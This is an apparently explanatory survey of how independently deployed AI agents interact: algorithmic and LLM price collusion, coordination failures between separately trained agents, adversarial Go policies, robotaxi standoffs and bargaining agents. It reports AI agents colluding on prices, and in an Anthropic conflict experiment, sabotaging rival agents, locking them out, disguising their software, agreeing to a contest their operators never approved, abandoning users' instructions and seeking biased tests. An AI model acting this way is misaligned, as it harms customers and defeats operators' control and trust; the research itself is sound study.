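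At that price each station can gain by cheating. If one charges 13.38 euros for a day while the other stays at 17.50, it earns 306 euros, or 34 more than before. If the other station responds by charging 12 euros for two days, and the cheater does the same, the cheater loses 30 euros on each of those days, which is more in total than it gained. Enforcement is a response like this one, which makes undercutting unprofitable. If the other station would instead keep charging 17.50 euros, nobody is enforcing the price, and a station that doesn't undercut is missing a chance to earn an extra 34 euros every day. Customers pay the same either way, so it is hard to tell from prices alone whether anyone is enforcing them.

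### Q-learners that retaliate

Economists usually reserve the word "collusion" for high prices that firms maintain through rewards and punishments. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether simple learning software would collude in this sense without being instructed to. It simulated two firms with similar products, where a small price cut wins some but not all of the rival's customers. Each firm could choose among 15 prices, from slightly below the Nash price to slightly above the monopoly price.

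Both firms used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that keeps a table of estimated long-run values. The table has an entry Q(s, p) for charging price p in situation s, where the situation is the pair of prices from the previous period. That makes 225 situations and 3,375 entries. After each period the algorithm updates the entry it has just used:

new Q(s, p) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, p) + α × (profit + δ × highest Q in the next situation)

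Here α is the speed of learning and δ is the weight on future profit. The algorithm usually charges the price with the highest value but sometimes picks one at random, less and less often as time passes. The last term in the formula makes enforcement possible, because the value of cutting the price today falls if a cut tends to lead to the rival charging less.

Calvano and colleagues measured the profit gain, which is 0% at the Nash profit and 100% at the monopoly profit. Across 10,000 combinations of learning speed and experimentation, the average gain was between 70% and 90%. In one combination they examined closely, both algorithms were playing a best response to each other in about half of the 1,000 sessions, and not doing so lowered an algorithm's payoff by only 0.2% on average. The algorithms punished price cuts for a limited period, then gradually returned to the old prices. With three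 or four firms, the gain was smaller but still substantial.

Lowering δ, the weight on future profit, should weaken collusion because later punishment then matters less. The gain did fall to 16% when δ was 0.35, and a gain of up to 12% could come from the coarse set of prices alone. But the gain rose slightly when δ fell further, which theory doesn't predict. Calvano and colleagues attribute this to a side effect of δ on the speed of learning.

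The obvious practical weakness is that, with mid-range settings, the algorithms took 850,000 periods to settle, or about eight years if they repriced every five minutes, although prices began to rise much earlier. The result also depends on the market and the algorithm. Most of the standard learning algorithms that Bichler and colleagues compared ended up pricing close to cost in a market where the cheaper seller makes every sale. In *Learning Market Competition in Shared Spectrum*, Zai and Berry (2026) simulated wireless companies that share radio frequencies and found that congestion could strengthen or weaken collusion, depending on the learning algorithm and on whether the companies chose prices or quantities.

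### Language models told to maximise profit

A language model doesn't need years of practice in the market. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested GPT-4 in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used, in runs of 300 periods. Each firm had its own agent. Before each decision, the agent read its cost, all prices from the last 100 periods, its own sales and profits, and the notes it had written in the previous period. Its instructions, written in everyday language, were to maximise long-run profit. They didn't mention punishment or that the rival was a computer program. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

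Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the instructions that differed by a few lines. The cautious version repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability. The exploratory version encouraged risky experiments and noted that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. Prices were above the competitive level in both cases. In 21 runs with the cautious version, profits came close to the monopoly level and prices sometimes went above it. The exploratory version led to lower prices, roughly halfway between the Nash and monopoly levels. The table gives averages over the last 50 periods and includes two later variations.

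| | Price | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 1.47 | 22.29 |
| GPT-4, exploratory | 1.69 | 28.62 |
| GPT-4, exploratory, told to prefer earlier profit | 1.69 | 28.25 |
| GPT-5.2, cautious | 1.79 | 27.19 |
| Monopoly | 1.92 | 33.75 |

Telling the agents to prefer earlier profit should have worked like lowering δ, but prices hardly changed, and the agents' notes mentioned price wars more often. The GPT-5.2 runs date from February 2026, so two years of model progress had not removed the effect.

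When one firm used the cautious instructions and the other the exploratory ones, both charged prices above the competitive level, but the exploratory agent charged less and earned more. An owner who expects a rival to use the cautious instructions therefore has a reason to choose the exploratory ones. If both owners reason this way, their choice of instructions restores some competition, though prices with two exploratory agents were still well above the Nash level.

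The same thing can happen to a seller facing automated buyers. Fish and colleagues also had pairs of GPT-4 agents bid for an item of equal value to both, in a repeated first-price auction. Agents reminded that lower bids mean lower payments each earned an average of 11.5% of the item's value, compared with 0.6% for agents reminded that higher bids win more often. In the second case, the auctioneer got nearly all the rest.

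Fish and colleagues tested whether the notes about price wars contributed to the high prices. They went back to early periods of finished runs, replaced an agent's notes with a single sentence about avoiding price wars, and had it choose a price again. Over 3,024 trials, this raised prices by an average of 0.039. Sentences that recommended undercutting lowered prices by 0.038. So the notes influence prices, but neither effect is large compared with the 0.45 gap between the Nash and monopoly prices.

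Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game in which three to eight agents paid the same wholesale price and each aimed to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they started to coordinate almost at once. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices, as an ordinary cartel does.

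Anthropic then removed all direct communication between the agents, and they used a public listings board to match each other's prices to the penny. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but it doesn't report the price levels. Matching alone is weak evidence of collusion, since sellers of identical goods would also match each other at competitive prices. Anthropic links the result to a wider tendency of similar agents to act alike. Separately trained agents built on different models may therefore find it harder to arrive at the same price.

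### What the agent gets to see

The same model can price high or low depending on how its owner connects it to the market. Bichler and colleagues ran Gemini 3 Flash in the winner-takes-all market they had used for the standard learners. In the full-record set-up, the model received the raw history of the last 100 periods, including the rival's prices, and chose one price every period. In the summary set-up, it received a summary of what its own prices had earned, without the rival's prices, and chose a probability for each of 21 prices once every 25 or 50 periods.

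When both sellers used the full-record set-up, prices stayed high and buyers kept 15% of the total gains from trade. When both used the summary set-up, prices fell to near cost and buyers kept 95%.

These set-ups differ in several ways, so Bichler and colleagues started from the full-record version, in a market like the one Fish and colleagues used, and changed one feature at a time. When the model chose probabilities instead of a single price, prices stayed at about the monopoly level. Hiding the rival's prices roughly halved the distance from the Nash price, and so did replacing the raw history with a summary. Making both changes lowered prices further, and the complete summary set-up brought them to 13% of the way from Nash to monopoly. The sizes of these effects are rough, because each version had only five runs and some results varied widely between runs. How often the model acts may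 also matter, but the tests don't isolate that effect.

The models' notes suggest why information matters so much. When models read raw histories and could see rival prices, 96% to 99% of their notes discussed the rival, for instance how to avoid a price war. When they read summaries and rival prices were hidden, 3% to 6% did. A model that sees both sets of prices can detect that the rival cuts prices after it does, whereas one that sees only a summary of its own profits finds that its high prices sold nothing and lowers them.

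### A high price and regular undercutting

Prices can hurt buyers without settling at one level. Bichler and colleagues describe a pattern they call anchor-and-harvest, in which one agent holds or keeps returning to a high price and another undercuts it to take the customers. It appeared when they paired a full-record agent with a summary agent, both choosing a price every period.

In one run, both agents could see rival prices. In each of the last 100 periods, the full-record agent charged the maximum, 0.36. The summary agent matched it two thirds of the time and otherwise charged 0.347, one step less. Each agent earned 130 units of profit when their prices were equal, but when the summary agent undercut, it earned 247 and the other earned nothing. The summary agent ended up with 66% of the profit, and buyers paid an average of 0.356, almost the most they were willing to pay.

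The full-record agent kept its high price after being undercut, so the undercutting was profitable. Nobody was enforcing the high price, by the definition above. The full-record agent served its owner poorly, the other agent served its owner very well, and buyers gained almost nothing.

In another run, the summary agent could not see the rival's prices. It learned from its own sales that it could still sell at high prices, and gradually raised its price while staying below the other agent's. The full-record agent would temporarily lower its price to win customers back, then raise it to near the top again. The average price was 0.26, lower than in the first run but still more than twice the top of the competitive range, 0.126. The summary agent took 71% of the profit, even though it had less information.

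These are single runs, so they show what can happen but not how often. Adding sellers did not reliably help buyers either. With three full-record agents, the price averaged 0.26 over the last 100 periods, but with four it stayed at the maximum from period 74 onwards. Three-seller markets that mixed the two kinds of agent ended at or near competitive prices. With another model, GPT-5.6 Terra, prices were again high, but a different agent took most of the profit, so an operator can't count on its own agent being the one that gains most.

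### Forcing one agent to cut its price

Whether agents enforce a high price depends on what they would do if one of them cheated. Tran and Yu (2026) test this in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* by experimenting on copies of a market.

1. They stop a running market and copy all of it, including every agent's history and notes and the random numbers that will affect later choices.
2. In the copy, they force one agent to cut its price for a single period, usually by 10%. They leave the original alone.
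3. They let both versions continue and compare the other agent's prices. Suppose both agents were charging 1.81 and the forced cut is to 1.63. If the other agent then charges 1.63 in the copy and 1.81 in the original, it has matched the cut in full, which counts as a response of 1.
4. They compare this response with that of a firm that only maximises its current profit.
5. They add up the profits of the agent that cut its price, over that period and several more, to see whether it earned more in the copy or in the original.

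The fourth step is needed because even a firm that isn't trying to punish a rival lowers its price when the rival does. At the car washes, when one station cuts its price by a euro, the other's best price falls by 25 cents. In the market that Calvano and colleagues used, a firm's best price falls by 29% to 44% of its rival's cut.

Fish and colleagues found that an agent's price tended to follow its rival's previous price, and took this as a sign of reward and punishment. Tran and Yu's results weaken this one argument. They found the same pattern, more strongly, in a model they had told to consider only the current period, when punishing a rival would serve no purpose.

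The audit detects punishment where there is good reason to expect it. When one seller in the pricing market was forced to cut its price, Q-learners cut theirs by 1.3 times as much, and the forced cut lost money. This result supports Calvano and colleagues' account of what their algorithms learn. The audit also detected punishment by language models that Tran and Yu had told to punish.

### The same price from two kinds of training

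Tran and Yu then used the audit on small language models that they had trained by reinforcement learning, mostly a version of Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters. Before training, this model charged far more than a monopolist would and earned very little. In some training runs, the agent competed against copies of itself (self-play), and in others against one of two fixed programs. One program played tit-for-tat, copying the agent's last price. The other, a cheater, undercut the monopoly price by 10% to 25% in about half of all periods, unless the agent deterred it with a costly price war.

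Afterwards, Tran and Yu paired each agent with a copy of itself. The table shows one training run of each kind, with profits given as multiples of the Nash profit.

| Rival in training | Profit | Response to a 10% cut | Does a cut pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of itself | about 1.05 | 0.00 | No clear gain or loss |
| Tit-for-tat | 1.50 | 0.00 | Yes |
| Cheater | 1.49 | 1.00 | No |

In self-play, the agent learned to add half a unit to its cost, close to the Nash markup of 0.47, whatever its rival did. When Tran and Yu multiplied all prices in the market by ten, it still added half a unit, so its markup was close to the competitive level only at the original scale.

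The agents trained against tit-for-tat and against the cheater both charged twice their cost, slightly more than a monopolist would. Their prices and profits looked alike, but they had learned different responses to price cuts. An agent trained against tit-for-tat learns that its own cuts don't pay, but it gets no practice in responding to a rival's cuts because tit-for-tat never cuts first. Two such agents keep the price high because each has learned to avoid a punishment that neither would carry out. An agent trained against the cheater learned to match each cut because this raised its profit in the next period. Two copies of this agent enforce the high price by matching each other's cuts, although nobody trained them to do so.

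If both owners had used tit-for-tat as the practice rival, either could raise its profit by cutting its price, at least until the other retrained its agent. Against an agent that had practised with the cheater, the same cut could lose money. An owner who doesn't know how its rival trained can't tell from the price which kind of agent it faces.

Enforcement was also fragile. Tran and Yu trained nine agents against the cheater, each from a different random starting point. When paired with copies of themselves, four agents enforced the high price, two of them only narrowly. Another three kept prices high, but cutting the price by 10% was profitable. The last two undercut their copies, which led to price wars. Even in the pairs that enforced the high price, cuts of up to 5% could be profitable because the price started above the monopoly level. With only nine runs, the true share of agents that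 enforce the high price could be anywhere from 14% to 79%.

None of the language models learned on its own to answer a cheater with a price war, though this would have deterred the cheating and been profitable. Each of the nine agents tried one only 5 to 23 times in roughly 40,000 answers to a cheat. When Tran and Yu forced a price war into one answer in ten during training, every run of the same model learned the strategy, but most used it only in situations like those where it had been forced. The models were small, and larger models or ones trained for longer might learn such strategies without that help. Nearly all the tests also paired an agent with a copy of itself, which resembles two firms buying the same product more than two firms developing their own.

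Language models without this training rarely punished price cuts. Tran and Yu tested nine in the pricing market, and only GPT-5.2 did so. It matched a 10% cut in full, but it reached cartel-like prices in two of eight sessions, and its average profit was not clearly above the Nash level. It also wrote about price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses. Models with downloadable weights wrote about them in up to 16% of their responses but did not retaliate, so an agent's writing about price wars is a poor guide to whether it will start one.

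### High prices by mistake

A long-standing objection to claims of algorithmic collusion is that high prices may just mean the algorithms have learned badly. Suppose both car washes charge 17.50 euros, and station A's agent tries 14 euros on a day when B's agent happens to be trying 10. A earns only 208 euros, so its agent gives up on 14. A would have earned 306 if B had charged its usual 17.50, but an agent that rarely experiments may never find this out.

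Tran and Yu found a mistake of this kind in a simulated asset market. Traders who knew the asset's value could earn more if they all placed smaller orders, because large orders move the price against them. Forward-looking Q-learners went 86% of the way from competitive trading to what a cartel would do. But when one agent traded more aggressively, it earned more and the other never reacted. A version that counted only the current period's profit, and so could not be deterred by later punishment, held back even more. The algorithms had abandoned aggressive orders because bad luck had made them look unprofitable. The bias disappeared once the algorithms also updated their estimates for orders they had not placed.

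Language models make other mistakes. Changing the currency unit shouldn't affect how high prices are compared with costs, but when Tran and Yu multiplied the unit by ten, the relative price level changed in six of the seven cases they tested. With the original unit, Qwen3-8B charged far above the monopoly price and earned less than the Nash profit, so its owner lost out along with the customers.

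Economists still disagree about how far this objection applies to Q-learning. Critics have raised it against algorithms that update only the value of the price they have just charged. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues reply in *Algorithmic Collusion* that the result depends on how such algorithms explore, and that those that explore at random do learn genuinely collusive strategies. Tran and Yu reach the same conclusion about the pricing market in their audit, but their trading result shows that the same family of algorithms can also produce a cartel-like outcome without enforcement.

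### High prices without threats

An operator can also keep prices high without making a mistake or threatening anyone. This is known as collusion without threats, after the title of a 2025 paper by Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues. The following example uses committing against a learner, which Deng and colleagues analysed.

Suppose drivers buy 1,000 litres a day from the cheaper of two petrol stations and will pay at most 10 cents a litre above cost. Station A sets its margin over cost at random each morning, with the same odds every day. The margin is always between 3.7 and 10 cents a litre. For any m from 3.7 up to but not including 10, the chance that the margin exceeds m cents is 3.7/m, so it is exactly 10 cents on 37% of days.

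Station B uses a no-regret learner. If B raises its margin, it earns more per litre but is the cheaper station less often. These effects cancel out exactly, so B averages about 37 euros a day at any margin from 3.7 cents to just under 10. A can change the lottery's odds very slightly so that a margin of just under 10 cents earns B the most, and B's agent then settles there. B sells petrol on the 37% of days when it is cheaper, and A sells on the rest. Each station averages about 37 euros a day. Drivers pay an average margin of about 7.4 cents, whereas competition on a single day would bring it close to zero.

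A's lottery doesn't depend on B's prices, so A can't use it to punish B. B's agent has learned the best reply to A's prices. A could make more by undercutting B for a while, but B's agent would gradually learn to charge less, which gives A a reason to keep to the lottery. If an auditor forced either station to cut its price for one day, the other would barely react.

Something similar happened by accident in one of Bichler and colleagues' tests. They paired a full-record agent with a simple rule that raises its price by one step after a sale and lowers it by one step after a period without sales. The agent began to match the rule's price, each shared sale triggered another increase, and both reached the maximum by period 21 and stayed there. The rule wasn't enforcing this price, since the agent could have averaged about 185 units of profit instead of 130 by undercutting the rule every other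 period.

### Why the cause changes the remedy

If agents enforce a high price, the remedy has to make enforcement harder. For example, a platform could delay or combine the price data it gives sellers' agents, so that they notice price cuts later or not at all. Bichler and colleagues suggest this, but in their results, hiding rival prices didn't always work. It lowered prices a lot when both sellers used similar agents, but prices stayed high in the run where a full-record agent kept returning to the top price.

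When a high price is a mistake, the owner of the algorithm loses money too, so it has a reason to buy better software, and a competitor that notices the mistake can profit from it. Stopping algorithms from punishing each other's price cuts wouldn't help, because punishment isn't what keeps the price high. However, better learning doesn't always help customers. In Calvano and colleagues' experiments, the profit gain tended to be largest when the algorithms explored extensively and learned slowly, which was also when they played best responses more often. If a regulator told firms to fix their algorithms' errors, the algorithms could learn to collude instead.

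Checking for collusion without threats means looking at how both sides choose their prices, because neither reacts suspiciously to a price cut. Giving only B a stricter learner, one with no swap regret, would not help, because B already responds as well as it can to A's lottery over prices. Requiring A to use one too would help, because Maiti and colleagues showed that two such learners can't keep prices high in a market like this one.

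When agents exchange messages, as in Anthropic's game, closing the channel removes the explicit agreement, which competition law is best equipped to handle. The price matching that continued without messages would need one of the other remedies, and choosing among them requires a test like Tran and Yu's.

Low prices can also be a sign of unhealthy competition. *Algorithmic Predation* (2025) simulated markets in which customers switch gradually and firms that can't make a profit leave permanently. When firms had different costs, profit-maximising learners adopted predatory pricing: they set low prices early on, drove a rival out, and then charged more. Overall welfare sometimes improved, because the early low prices outweighed the later increases and the firms that left were usually the less efficient ones. If an authority made every deep price cut profitable in order to break up enforcement,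 it could therefore help a low-cost firm drive out its competitors.

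## Failures between agents that never trained together

When agents work together to keep prices high, their cooperation harms customers. In many other settings, cooperation would benefit both operators and outsiders, but the agents fail to cooperate because their training never prepared them for each other. This can happen even if nobody intends to exploit anyone.

*Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* (Clifton, 2020) treats AI developers' choices of which agents to deploy as moves in a game. Ideally, the choices would form an equilibrium, meaning that no developer would gain by deploying a different agent, and the agents' joint behaviour would be good by some standard of welfare and fairness. But a game like this usually has many equilibria, and each developer chooses its agent without seeing the others. The outcome then depends heavily on whether each agent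 was trained against copies of itself, against rivals' agents or in a simulator that all the developers share.

A developer can most easily have its agent practise with copies of itself, because this needs nobody else's permission, though self-play only tests the agent with partners that learned exactly what it learned. Practising with a rival's agent would help more, but the rival may refuse to share a copy, since anyone who has one can practise exploiting it. The copy also goes out of date when the rival retrains its agent. In a shared simulator, agents could learn to deal with each other without any developer handing over its software. This would still leave out developers who didn't take part and rare, high-stakes situations that nobody thought to simulate. A developer working alone can create varied practice partners, as Weis and colleagues did, but it has to guess which kinds of agent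 its own will meet.

### Conventions that don't match

Suppose two companies' delivery robots meet head-on in a corridor. Each can move to its own left or its own right. They pass if both make the same choice and block each other if they don't. The companies separately train their robots in self-play, and Company A's happen to settle on right while Company B's settle on left. The table shows each robot's score, with 1 for passing and 0 for blocking.

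| | Meets A's robot | Meets B's robot |
|---|---|---|
| **A's robot** | 1 | 0 |
| **B's robot** | 0 | 1 |

Each company's robots get a perfect score in its own tests but score zero with the other company's robots. A robot that chose its side by tossing a coin would score a half in both cases.

*ConventionPlay* (2026) describes a convention as a feature of two agents' joint behaviour that is enough, once known, for them to coordinate. "Always move right" is one example. The usual test for mismatched conventions comes from *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020), which compares agents' scores with their training partners (self-play) to their scores with partners from other training runs (cross-play). Its main test was Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints. Agents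 trained by a leading self-play method averaged 23.97 out of 25 with their training partners and 2.52 with agents from other runs of the same method. In one mismatched pair, an agent hinted at a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

Other-Play is their remedy. It trains an agent to do well with a partner whose view of the game has been scrambled in a way that makes no difference to the rules. If J is the joint score, π₁ and π₂ are the two players' policies and φ is a relabelling that leaves the game unchanged, such as swapping two colours in Hanabi, Other-Play maximises:

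average over all φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂))

Hu and colleagues illustrate this with ten levers. Two strangers each pull one, and they get a reward only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers give a reward of 1 and the tenth gives 0.9. Self-play agents settle on one of the nine, so two that trained separately match only one time in nine and average 0.11. Other-Play agents choose the tenth lever because it is the only one that can't be confused with another when the levers are relabelled, so they get 0.9 with any partner trained the same way. The corridor has no such third option, so Other-Play can't raise the average above a half there.

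In Hanabi, Other-Play raised the cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32, and to 22.07 when the agents also had to predict which of their cards were playable. It also seemed to help agents play with people. Twenty board game club members averaged 15.75 with an Other-Play agent and 9.15 with a strong self-play agent.

Other-Play requires every developer to adopt it and to know the game's symmetries. Even that may not be enough, because the method can have several best solutions that are incompatible with one another. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) shows this, and also that Other-Play doesn't choose among those solutions consistently.

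Separate runs of one program may also be a poor stand-in for separate developers. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues tested this in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) by comparing 11 versions of Other-Play that differed in details such as the type of neural network. In Yokai, another cooperative card game, agents averaged 4.89 with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions. Differences in code therefore mattered little there when every agent used the same algorithm, but competing operators usually haven't agreed on one.

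### Coding agents that write compatible policies

Findings about purely cooperative games have changed with recent language models. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a description of a game and two hours to write a program that plays it. The instructions, worded differently for each run, asked for a program that would work with independently written partners. The agents had no access to programs from other runs, so they had to test their programs against copies or against partners they wrote themselves, as Claude Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model, did.

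One of the games was Overcooked V2, in which two players prepare meals together in a kitchen. Across its six layouts, agents trained by ordinary self-play scored an average of about 171 with their own partners and −17 with partners from other runs. Programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 averaged about 185 with their own partners and 176 with partners from other runs. Programs written by models from different developers also worked together, and the best mixed pairing across the games tested was Claude Fable 5.1 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. To succeed in some layouts, players must form a convention during the game, and the programs did so.

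Weaker models wrote programs that did worse, both with their own copies and with other partners. Pretraining may also have helped the strongest models. Both Claude models could name the six kitchen layouts. GPT-6 Astra could name none of them, but its programs still beat every older method. Chirra and colleagues also found strong results on two newly designed layouts, so the models had not simply memorised solutions. But they accept that shared knowledge from pretraining may help independently written programs fit together, so developers who train on much of the same text may be less separate than their private training suggests.

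In Hanabi, compatibility can depend heavily on a shared background. One reinforcement learning method scored 24.43 with partners from its other training runs, almost as much as in self-play. It scored 4.41 with a bot that follows conventions popular among human players. Claude Fable 5.1's programs scored 14.87 with that bot when the model had no description of the conventions, and 20.25 when it had one. The bot scores 21.05 with copies of itself. A written convention can therefore replace much of joint training, provided that both sides adopt the same one.

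The instructions also mattered. When Chirra and colleagues asked for the highest possible score with copies of the same agent, more capable models scored higher, but their scores dropped more with partners from other runs. An operator that tests its agents only in-house could therefore make them harder for others to work with by using better models.

### Two ideas of a fair split

The corridor robots have no conflict of interest, because neither company cares which side they use. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies games in which the operators do care which outcome their agents settle on. Suppose the two companies' agents must agree on a schedule for a shared loading bay. The payoffs below come from one of the paper's games, with A's listed first.

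| | B picks schedule 1 | B picks schedule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **A picks schedule 1** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A picks schedule 2** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

An agent trained to maximise the combined payoff picks schedule 1, which is worth 5 in total instead of 4. An agent trained to protect whichever side does worse picks schedule 2, which gives that side 2 instead of 1. An agent trained to maximise the product of the two average payoffs prefers to toss a coin between the schedules, for averages of 3 and 1.5. None of these standards favours a particular company. But if A's agent follows the first and B's the second, both companies get nothing, even though both agents were willing to cooperate. These agents know all the payoffs and disagree about which standard to apply, whereas the agents in Xie's failed sale shared a rule of fairness but disagreed about what the product was worth.

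If one schedule gave the two agents payoffs of 3 and 2, and the other gave them 2 and 3, a coin toss between the schedules would satisfy any impartial standard. Stastny and colleagues therefore locate the difficulty in asymmetric games, where reasonable standards lead to different outcomes. They use the term "normative disagreement" for a clash between agents trained on these different standards.

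Punishment can make these failures worse. Some of the agents studied cooperate according to one standard and retaliate when a partner seems to cheat. In one game, two players move on a grid and can collect certain coins only together. Always collecting those coins together gives the highest total but benefits one player more, so an agent that aims to reduce inequality sometimes lets the player who gains less take a coin alone. The retaliating agents classified some of these moves as cheating and punished them, even though the partner was following its own standard of fairness.

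Separately trained agents usually cooperated in games like the prisoner's dilemma, which has one obvious way to cooperate. In asymmetric games, separately trained agents that shared a standard did slightly worse than agents trained together, and those without a shared standard did much worse. These agents also fully knew each other's payoffs, which privately trained agents often would not.

Stastny and colleagues then built agents that accept several standards. If such an agent sees its partner following another standard on its list, it picks again from the list. It punishes only behaviour that fits none of the standards. Two agents failed to coordinate only when their lists had nothing in common.

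Flexibility has a price, though. A flexible agent gives way to one that insists on a single standard. Suppose each operator can deploy either a flexible agent or one that insists on the schedule it prefers, and that two flexible agents end up on each schedule half the time. Ignoring the rounds they lose while searching, the operators' payoffs are:

| | B's agent is flexible | B's agent insists on schedule 2 |
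|---|---|---|
| **A's agent is flexible** | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| **A's agent insists on schedule 1** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

This is a game of chicken between the operators. Each gains by insisting if it expects the other's agent to give way. If both expect this, both insist and the loading bay stays empty.

### Three agents with incompatible instructions

In an experiment published in August 2026, Anthropic told three copies of the same Claude model to rewrite the server-side code of one shared software system, each in a different programming language, so they could not all succeed. None knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic tested several models, running 120 episodes of up to four hours with each.

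With every model, the agents soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged the others' work and protected their own, for instance by shutting down competing programs, locking other agents out and disguising their software as someone else's.

Anthropic sorted the endings into four groups. An episode ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one refused to go on, and by truce if all three agreed to stand down or settle the matter another way. The rest never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. Most episodes with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled. Most episodes with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled in some way within two hours.

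The 98% figure overstates how peaceful Mythos 5 was. In some episodes with Mythos 5 and its predecessor, Mythos Preview, one agent first won by force, then later reversed what it had done and made a truce. Anthropic concludes that more capable models don't necessarily coordinate better and can take forceful action faster. In a system serving real customers, those customers could have suffered before any truce.

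It is also unclear whether a truce serves the operators. In many successful episodes, the agents apologised, removed their malicious code and asked a human to step in, as all three operators would probably have preferred. In several Mythos 5 episodes, however, the agents agreed to a binding performance contest between the languages, which their operators had never approved, and the losers abandoned their users' instructions. In one case, the agent assigned the language Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but were likely to favour Rust.

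All three agents were copies of one developer's model, so the experiment tests conflicting goals and not separate training. Agents from different developers might find it harder to recognise each other's attempts at a truce, but they might also be less likely to escalate in the same way at the same time. The experiment can't show which effect would be larger.

Another Anthropic experiment shows that agents can cause trouble by behaving alike. The agents had to get jobs accepted by a shared system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They flooded it with automated requests, up to 30 a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. If a system picks requests at random, an agent that sends more of them gets a larger share as long as the others don't do the same. Here they all did, and anyone else who relied on the system would have had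 to wait too.

A copy is the ideal partner in the corridor, because both robots should make the same choice, but identical habits are a problem in a queue, where agents need to take turns. In another test, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same moment gave their branch of a shared project the same name. Anthropic expects agents in the real world to vary more, since they will have different backgrounds and often different developers. Separate training could therefore reduce congestion while making it harder for agents to share conventions.

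The models' developer also ran both experiments, on tasks it designed, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often such conflicts would occur in ordinary use.

### A policy built to beat one opponent

Self-play can leave an agent exploitable even in the board game Go, where it should be safer than in pricing because one side's win is the other's loss, as in two-player poker. KataGo, a program trained mainly by self-play, plays Go better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained another program solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although human amateurs could beat it. It won by leading KataGo into positions that KataGo badly misjudged.

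Self-play brought KataGo close enough to an equilibrium to beat strong players, but it left weaknesses that games against its own copies never exposed. These have been hard to fix. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng, Euan McLean and colleagues tested three kinds of defence. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers defeated all three.

Like the extorters that Weis and colleagues trained, the attackers needed a lot of practice against their target. Private training would normally prevent that practice. A counterpart with an unusual style could still expose a similar weakness by accident, though the Go experiments don't show how likely that is.

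### Driverless cars from different companies

Traffic is an obvious place for separately trained agents to meet, and the best measurements so far of how they drive together are reassuring within narrow limits. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) trained driving policies in five separate runs and then mixed them in simulated traffic. With one set of policies adapted from Singapore to Boston, cars reached their goals 88.5% of the time when driving among cars from the same run and 88.2% of the time among cars from other runs. Across 29 such comparisons in Boston and Pittsburgh, mixing the runs never lowered the success rate by more than half a percentage point.

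All five runs used the same method, so they provide little evidence about agents trained by rival companies. Each run also started from a policy that imitated human drivers, and the training penalised departures from it. Imitating human drivers probably gave these policies a shared convention, which the corridor robots lacked.

Self-play can leave a driving policy less prepared for drivers that behave differently from it. The policy in *CounterPlay* (2026) still had trouble yielding and reaching its goal in time after 100 billion steps of self-play, in which it met only copies of itself. More of the same training barely helped. Its score rose by almost 8 points on average, and by 10 points in traffic replayed from recordings, when it returned to the moments before its failures and learned other driving styles from there. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), a self-play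 policy was involved in 15 collisions with other vehicles in simulated tests, two of them because it failed to yield at a four-way stop.

Driverless taxis from Waymo, Amazon's Zoox and Tesla now encounter one another on the streets of Austin, Texas. Herger (2026), in *First Robotaxi Triell*, describes a video of a standoff between one car from each company. He argues that developers prepared these cars for the erratic behaviour of humans, and that other robotaxis are erratic in a different way. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), reports, citing the person who filmed it, that the street was narrow and had parked cars on both sides. The Waymo kept edging forward, while the Tesla repeatedly backed up and advanced again without clearing the way.

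About a week later, *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* (Alvarez, 2026) reported another standoff, which began when a Waymo turned into the wrong lane. This looks more like one car's mistake than a clash of conventions. Human drivers also block each other on narrow streets, and these anecdotes don't show whether autonomous cars do it more often. But people can wave each other through. A company can program its cars to back up whenever they meet an obstacle, which works well until they meet another company's car with the same rule.

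## What a more capable agent gains for its operator

When two agents understand each other perfectly, the one that bargains better still gets its operator better terms. This is true even if neither agent learns during the dealings, which means neither can exploit how the other learns. The best evidence comes from language models that haggle in ordinary English.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this with real belongings. In December 2025, 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office each spent up to ten minutes telling Claude what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. Anthropic turned each interview into instructions for an agent, gave each agent $100 to spend, and put all 69 in a marketplace on the company's Slack. The agents wrote listings, made offers and closed deals without consulting anyone.

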